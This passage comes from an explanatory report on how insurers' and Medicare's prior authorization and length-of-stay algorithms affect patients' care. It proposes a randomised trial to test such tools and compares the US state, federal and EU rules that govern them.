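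Use of these trips fell by 72 percent, and total Medicare spending on the patients fell by about $1 billion over the study period. Emergency department visits and unplanned admissions fell slightly, and deaths did not change. For most patients, the programme seems to have removed trips that did not improve their health.

Less reassuringly, the share of patients with kidney failure who needed emergency dialysis in a given quarter rose by 0.5 percentage points from a base of 2.3 percent, an increase of about a fifth. The share who had any scheduled dialysis fell by 0.8 points. The evaluators considered these changes small and found no rise in admissions for complications of kidney failure. But 64 percent of the ambulance companies, clinics and doctors they surveyed in the second group of states said that some patients had delayed or cancelled treatment after a refusal. Ambulance companies were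 losing business, so their answers should be treated with some caution.

Many of those refusals probably followed the rules. Medicare pays for such a trip only if the patient is confined to bed or needs an ambulance for medical reasons, and it doesn't cover wheelchair vans. Some people had used ambulances because they had no other affordable way to reach a clinic. The evaluators did not judge whether the rules were right. Nurses reviewed the requests, so the programme shows what people can achieve by enforcing a fairly clear rule in a service with a history of fraud, but not what an algorithm would achieve.

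### Care that patients did not get under WISeR

WISeR also operates in traditional Medicare. Researchers published the first study of its effects in October 2026, as a letter in *JAMA*. They used electronic health records to compare the six WISeR states with the rest of the country, from two years before the launch to six months after. According to the University of Minnesota, steroid injections for back pain fell by 15 percent and other targeted services by about 20 percent. Use of services that CMS had planned to include but never did showed no significant change, so the approval requirement is the most likely cause of the declines.

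Injections were down about 21 percent in the first quarter and 9 percent in the second, while other services were down 21 percent and then 18 percent. Michael Barnett, a physician and co-author, thinks doctors "may be adapting rapidly to the new system", according to Brown University's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026).

Delay could explain part of the early fall. If approval postponed every injection by three weeks, the first quarter would lose three of its 13 weeks of injections, or 23 percent, even if every patient eventually had one. KFF Health News reported such delays. The second quarter is therefore a better guide to how much care patients missed, although it covers only three months.

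The study can't distinguish refused requests from requests that doctors never made. It also didn't measure patients' health, so it can't yet show whether patients needed the care they missed. CMS could report lower spending whether or not they needed it.

### Separating the algorithm from the insurer

None of these studies isolates the effect of an algorithm. A Medicare Advantage plan may require approval, limit which facilities members can use, negotiate lower prices, charge copayments and employ staff to plan discharges. Roy and colleagues say it is unclear which of these practices shortened stays. The choice of facility could itself affect health. In a study of more than 44,000 stroke patients, announced by the University of Utah in March 2026, Medicare Advantage members went to highly rated nursing facilities and home health agencies less often.

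The Ohio data come from 2015 and 2016, and the Senate investigators found that Humana had used naviHealth since 2017. Humana's members were therefore going to rehabilitation hospitals less often when the company apparently didn't yet have access to nH Predict. The data on extra deaths also end in 2017, so those deaths can't be attributed to the tool as insurers use it now. For the same reason, similar outcomes across Medicare Advantage don't show that the tool is safe.

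WISeR simultaneously introduced an approval requirement, review software, and vendors paid from savings. Even a careful study of its patients' health would measure the combined effect of all three.

### A trial of the tool itself

To isolate the algorithm, an insurer has to change it while leaving everything else alone. Suppose an insurer wants to use a tool that predicts length of stay. It could divide nursing facilities at random into three groups:

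- Staff and reviewers work without an estimate.
- They see the estimate, but have no target based on it.
- They see the estimate, and case managers have a target for staying close to it.

Coverage rules, staffing and payment would be the same in all three groups. Comparing the first two groups would measure the effect of the estimate, and comparing the last two would measure the effect of the target. Creating a target like naviHealth's just to test it would be hard to justify, so an insurer should include the third group only if it already uses such a target. The insurer should assign whole facilities to each group and give each group separate case managers, because a case manager who has seen many estimates may apply what she has learned to patients who have no estimate.

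If the insurer intends to use the tool everywhere, it can introduce it to facilities in a random order, a few each month. The analysis would then estimate:

outcome = facility effect + month effect + β × tool

Here *tool* is 1 once a facility has started using it and 0 before, and β is the tool's effect. Facilities have to start using the tool in random order. CMS instead began its ambulance programme in states with especially heavy use, where it saved $481 per patient each quarter, compared with $112 in the states that joined later. Asher and colleagues thought the later states were a better guide to national savings.

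The owners should choose the outcomes before the trial starts, so that nobody can later select the flattering ones.

| Outcome | How to measure it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Function | An assessor who doesn't know the patient's group visits 90 days after the patient leaves hospital | The tool may change discharge dates, so measuring at discharge would compare patients at different stages of recovery |
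| Return to hospital and death | Medicare records over 90 days, reported separately and combined | A patient who dies can't return to hospital, so deaths can make readmissions look better |
| Family burden | Monthly questions about hours of unpaid care, lost work and money spent | A shorter stay may move the work to relatives |
| Wrongful denials | Independent clinicians read a random sample | A refusal can break the rules without changing average health |

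The trial must be large enough to rule out serious harm. Suppose 11 percent of patients normally die within 90 days, and the owners would reject the tool if it might add one percentage point or more. If the tool is harmless, the number of patients needed in each group for an 80 percent chance of showing this is:

n = 7.84 × 2 × 0.11 × 0.89 / 0.01² ≈ 15,400

Patients in the same facility tend to have similar outcomes, which could double the number needed in each group to about 31,000, or 62,000 for two groups. That is too many for a small plan, but naviHealth could affect the care of more than 15 million people in 2023. At Medicare Advantage's average rate of use, those people would have about 645,000 nursing-facility stays a year, and the trial would need just under a tenth of them.

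An average can also hide harm to a minority. If the tool added five deaths per 100 among the sickest tenth of patients and prevented half a death per 100 among everyone else, the overall death rate would rise by only 0.05 per 100. The owners should report results separately for the sickest patients and for those who live alone. They should define the sickest by age, earlier hospital stays and a test of function on arrival, rather than by a count of diagnoses, which depends on how thoroughly a plan records them. A tenth of each group is 3,100 patients. With a death rate of 25 percent among them, the margin of error would be about 2.2 percentage points, and wider after allowing for similar outcomes among patients in the same facility. The owners may need a longer trial to rule out smaller harms to these patients.

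An independent committee should check for harm during the trial, using a stopping rule that the owners publish in advance. If it checks deaths five times at the usual 5 percent significance level, it has about a 14 percent chance of at least one false alarm. A threshold of about 1.6 percent at each check would lower that chance to 5 percent. The committee might reasonably accept a higher chance, because stopping only returns patients to the previous way of reviewing their care. It should also be able to stop the trial for the sickest patients alone.

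The owners also need a rule for deciding whether to expand a tool's use. CMS's *Prior Authorization of Repetitive, Scheduled Non-Emergent Ambulance Transport* reports that before CMS decided to extend the ambulance programme, its chief actuary certified that doing so would reduce Medicare spending, and the health secretary considered the interim evaluations. For a length-of-stay tool, the owners could require that the whole confidence interval for extra deaths lie below one percentage point, and that patients' function and the burden on families stay within limits set in advance. They should consider the savings only if the tool meets those conditions.

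## Who is required to test, and what they must show

Such a trial would go far beyond what the law requires of an insurer. None of the main US rules requires an insurer or hospital to show, before using a care allocation tool, that the tool's label matches patients' need or that its refusals are correct. Most of these rules govern how staff decide individual cases or require organisations to publish figures afterwards.

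| Rule | Whom it binds | What it demands | When | Would it have exposed the Optum score? | Would it have exposed nH Predict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage coverage rule (2024) | Medicare Advantage plans | Decide each case on the patient's own condition | During use, with audits later | No, it covers coverage decisions, not care management | Partly, it bars ending payment on a prediction alone |
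| Section 1557 rule on decision tools (2024) | Hospitals, insurers and others with federal health funding | Make reasonable efforts to find and reduce the risk of discrimination | Before and during use | Only if someone compared patients' health as well as their costs | Only if a protected group fared worse |
| Prior authorization reporting (2026) | Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and marketplace plans | Publish approval and denial rates | After use | No | No |
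| California's SB 1120 (2025) | Insurers under state regulation | Consider the patient's own records and leave medical refusals to clinicians | During use | No | No, state law doesn't reach Medicare Advantage |
| EU AI Act | Developers and public bodies in the EU | Document what the data measure, check for bias, assess effects on people's rights | Before and during use, once the duties apply | Possibly, in a public programme | Possibly, in a public programme |

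### The patient's own condition

Since January 2024, Medicare Advantage plans have had to base medical necessity decisions on the patient's history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024) says that a plan may use software to predict how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility, but can't end payment because of the prediction alone. Someone has to reassess the patient before the plan sends a termination notice, and payment can stop only if the patient no longer needs that level of care. If the patient files a fast appeal, the plan has to prove that stopping payment was correct.

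Plans also can't use AI to change their coverage criteria over time. This would rule out the spiral in the earlier example, where an insurer kept retraining its model on stays it had cut short. Where Medicare's own criteria are incomplete, a plan may add others, but it must publish them with evidence that the clinical benefits are highly likely to outweigh the harms, including harm from delayed care.

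A plan also cannot send a patient to a cheaper kind of facility than the doctor ordered if the patient meets Medicare's criteria for the one ordered. Insurers still refused more than half of requests for rehabilitation hospitals in June 2024, five months after the rule took effect. That gives CMS a good reason to check whether plans broke the rule, though it doesn't prove they did, because some of those patients may not have met the criteria.

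The rule would have helped Frances Walter, whose coverage ended after a medical director cited nH Predict's estimate, but it does much less about the pressure on staff. A plan could reassess every patient and still judge its case managers by how closely stays match the estimates, because the rule doesn't cover staff targets. An auditor reading that plan's files one at a time would find a reassessment in each. She would have to compare many patients' last covered days with their predicted dates to detect the match between them, which doctors and patient advocates in several states called a "suspicious coincidence," according to Becker's.

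CMS checks compliance mainly after the fact. Its *Audit Protocol and Data Request* describes how it audits plans' reviews of care, and a senior official said in 2023 that it could fine plans that broke the new rules or suspend their enrolment. Under CMS's *Annual Data Submission* instructions, plans also list all their internal coverage criteria each January, including those their contractors use. The public may find these criteria harder to find. CMS's *Response to comments (60-day)* records complaints that plans still make them difficult to locate, but CMS treated those complaints as outside the scope of that data collection.

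CMS's 2024 guidance says that plans "should" make sure a tool doesn't create or worsen bias before they adopt it. This is the closest CMS comes to requiring a test before use, but the guidance doesn't specify a test or a passing result. CMS proposed firmer rules on AI in Medicare Advantage in November 2024 but left them out of the final version in April 2025.

### Looking for discrimination

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024, HHS, the US health department, explicitly applied it to "patient care decision support tools", which include software for prior authorization. In its Federal Register explanation (2024), HHS cites both the 2019 study of the Optum score and the press reports on nH Predict. HHS treats those reports as showing that the tool led to denials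 without regard to patients' circumstances, although no court has decided whether it did.

Under the regulation, as published in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), hospitals and insurers have an ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure a protected characteristic, such as race or age. They must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. These duties took effect on 1 May 2025.

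The duty to identify tools depends on their inputs, but the fault in the Optum score was in its label. A hospital would probably have had to list the score because the score used age and sex, but the hospital's next steps would have mattered more than the listing. HHS's *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025) suggests checking whether a tool's output varies with its measurements of race or another protected characteristic. A model that never receives a patient's race automatically passes that check for race. The letter also suggests auditing tools in real-world use, which could have exposed the problem if the auditor had compared patients' health and not just their costs.

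HHS did not require organisations to identify every tool whose inputs indirectly measure race or disability, because there are so many possible indirect measures. But it counts published research as a way for hospitals to learn that a tool is risky, so a large hospital that buys a cost-based score today would struggle to claim that nobody could have known of the risk. HHS expects less of small providers, and judges each case on factors such as the organisation's resources and what the vendor disclosed.

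HHS declined to require hospitals and insurers to tell patients about these tools, citing the cost and how often the tools change.

#### What changed in 2026

The rule on decision tools remains in force after a court challenge to other parts of the 2024 regulation. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) explains that the court struck down only provisions on gender identity and left the rest of the regulation in effect.

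A separate change may matter more: in July 2026, HHS removed liability for *disparate impact* from its Title VI regulations, with immediate effect. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bars racial discrimination in federally funded programmes, and disparate impact is harm that falls more heavily on one group even if nobody intended it. The section 1557 regulation borrows specific prohibitions from the Title VI rules, so the change probably makes it harder to act against a tool like the Optum score, whose makers left out race and apparently intended no racial gap. HHS will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination.

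HHS argues that the old rules encouraged organisations to balance racial numbers to avoid investigations. That is a fair concern about a plan that chooses its model to produce a certain share of Black patients. It applies less to comparing how sick patients of different races are at the same score, because a hospital could respond to the result by choosing a training label closer to need, without using race to select anyone.

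LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) notes that the change applies only to Title VI, so HHS's separate age and disability rules remain. Those rules leave more room for a complaint that a length-of-stay tool harms disabled patients who recover slowly. Some state laws also still bar disparate impact, including a growing number aimed at AI, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025).

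### Published figures and software disclosures

A rule that CMS issued in January 2024 required Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and marketplace plans to publish their first yearly prior authorization figures by the end of March 2026. The figures combine all medical services other than drugs, so they would have hidden the rise in UnitedHealthcare's denials of post-acute care. They also can't show when an insurer stops paying during a stay, or which patients a risk score fails to flag.

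A different HHS rule, from 2024, requires developers of certified health record software to give users information about the predictive tools they supply, including whether a tool uses race, age or disability, and to publish a summary of how they manage the tools' risks. A hospital could use this information to ask better questions about a built-in risk score. However, HHS proposed in December 2025 to remove these "model card" requirements, so buyers can't be sure they will stay in force. The rule generally doesn't cover an insurer's own review software.

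### State laws and attempts to override them

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), the best-known state law on insurers' use of AI, amended the state's health plan and insurance laws from January 2025. A tool that contributes to a decision must take account of the patient's medical history, the circumstances the doctor describes and other clinical information in the records. It can't base the decision "solely on a group dataset", according to Proskauer's *This New Year, California Imposes Guardrails on the Use of AI* (2024). Only a clinician can refuse care as medically unnecessary.

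SB 1120 appears to cover reviews before, during and after treatment, and includes disclosure and audit requirements, according to Fenwick's *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*. Ending a patient's coverage solely because of nH Predict's estimate would break the law's ban on relying only on group data. But federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage, where the dispute over nH Predict arose. State insurance laws also generally don't apply to employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves.

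Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed related laws in 2025. The details differ, but all four restrict insurers' use of software to refuse care. Texas goes further than most by barring automated systems from making these refusals even in part. If a rule requires only that a human make the decision, a clinician could still comply while spending a second on each file.

The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws in general. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing them. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws the administration considers too burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, which would take an act of Congress or a successful lawsuit.

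### What courts required of Idaho and Arkansas

Public programmes must also satisfy the constitutional guarantee of due process, which requires the government to treat people fairly before it takes away a benefit they are entitled to. Idaho's Medicaid programme used a formula to set yearly care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. When many budgets fell, participants sued, and the state refused to reveal the formula, claiming it was a trade secret. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a federal court ordered the state to disclose it.

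The participants' experts could then examine how the state had built the formula, and they found that it relied on incomplete and faulty records. In 2016 the court ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it violated due process. It ordered the state to correct the formula, test it regularly and give participants a better way to challenge their budgets. That order is the closest any legal requirement in this area comes to an audit of the model itself.

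Arkansas lost on narrower grounds. In 2016 its Medicaid programme began using an algorithm, rather than nurses, to set the weekly hours of home care for disabled people. One woman with cerebral palsy went from 56 hours a week to 32. The lawsuits revealed that the software mishandled cerebral palsy and diabetes. But in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, the state's courts blocked the system because officials had adopted it without proper public notice and comment. A state could meet that requirement and still use a bad formula.

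Neither case would have helped the patients who missed out because of the Optum score, since nobody has a legal right to a place in a hospital's care management programme. Private insurers also aren't usually bound by due process as state agencies are. The cases are more useful as evidence about secrecy, because in both states serious faults became known after people outside the agency could examine how the system worked.

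### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classes software as high-risk if public authorities, or companies acting for them, use it to decide who can receive essential benefits, including health care, or to reduce or withdraw those benefits. Before selling the system, the developer must manage its risks, document it and assess whether it meets the Act's requirements. A public body must also assess the system's effect on people's fundamental rights before first using it.

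The Act requires developers to state their assumptions about what their data "are supposed to measure and represent", which bears directly on label choice. A developer who wrote "we assume that spending measures medical need" would at least give an auditor a claim to test. The Act also requires developers to look for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination, but Ceccon and colleagues note that the law does not define how to do this in practice. A developer could run only the cost comparison that the Optum score passed and believe it had complied.

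The Act would not cover every European version of the two main cases. For private health insurance, it lists risk assessment and pricing as high-risk uses, so an insurer's software for refusing claims may not count as high-risk. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind. A public body planning a purchase should confirm which date applies.

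### Objections to testing

Testing a label doesn't require the vendor's code, and vendors can share patients' scores under a confidentiality agreement. Vendors say that disclosure would give away trade secrets, and they have a legitimate interest in protecting code that took years to develop. An insurer may also worry that doctors would tailor their requests to a published approval threshold. Coverage criteria should still be public, because patients and doctors need to know the rules used to decide their cases. Medicare Advantage plans already have to publish theirs.

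Cost is a stronger objection for small organisations. During the Section 1557 rulemaking, some commenters said that hospitals can't realistically audit every algorithm they use, because they seldom design these tools or understand how the tools work. They also warned that extra checks would add to staff burnout. In response, HHS asked only for reasonable efforts, and it doesn't require buyers to obtain the vendor's training data.

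For a large insurer, testing is cheap compared with the money at stake. Suppose three clinicians each review the same 300 refused requests, spending half an hour on each request at $150 an hour. The review costs $67,500, about what a plan saves when 14 patients leave a nursing facility a week early. A small hospital could reasonably ask the vendor to pay for the test.

National insurers also object to following different rules in each state. Reporting forms, definitions and deadlines do vary, and members eventually pay for the extra administration. But an insurer can often meet several states' rules on refusals at once by having a qualified clinician make each decision from the patient's own records. A single federal standard would answer the objection better, if it included a test of the label and of wrongful denials. Overriding state laws without such a standard would lower insurers' costs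 by removing protections.

### What a buyer can demand by contract

Buyers can make disclosure a condition of the contract without waiting for these rules to improve. These buyers include hospitals choosing a risk score, insurers hiring a review company, and employers or state agencies paying an insurer to run their health plans. HHS's 2025 letter recommends a modest version, in which purchasing staff ask vendors about a tool's inputs and prefer those who answer, but buyers should ask for more than inputs.

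| Document or right | What the contract should require | What it could have revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Target and label | What the tool is for, exactly what it predicts, which records it learned from, and notice of any change | The Optum score used cost to represent need |
| Audit results | Patients' health compared at equal scores, the share of sampled refusals that were wrong, and the confidence intervals | Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score |
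| Pay terms | The full payment formula, with a worked example of what the vendor earns from a wrongful denial | naviHealth offered to share in the savings from managing care |
| Staff targets | Goals, bonuses and grounds for discipline for everyone who handles cases, including subcontractors' staff | Case managers had to keep stays within 1 percent of the estimates |
| Access for outside testers | Scores, decisions, dates and health outcomes, with a right to publish the findings | How often coverage ended on the predicted day |

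The contract should also let the buyer suspend the tool without penalty if the vendor withholds a document or the tool fails a test whose limit both sides agreed in advance. An insurer that shares in the savings may be reluctant to use these rights, so the employer or public programme paying the insurer should hold them too. Small hospitals may lack the bargaining power to get these terms alone, but several could buy together and refuse bids from vendors that won't disclose what their models predict.
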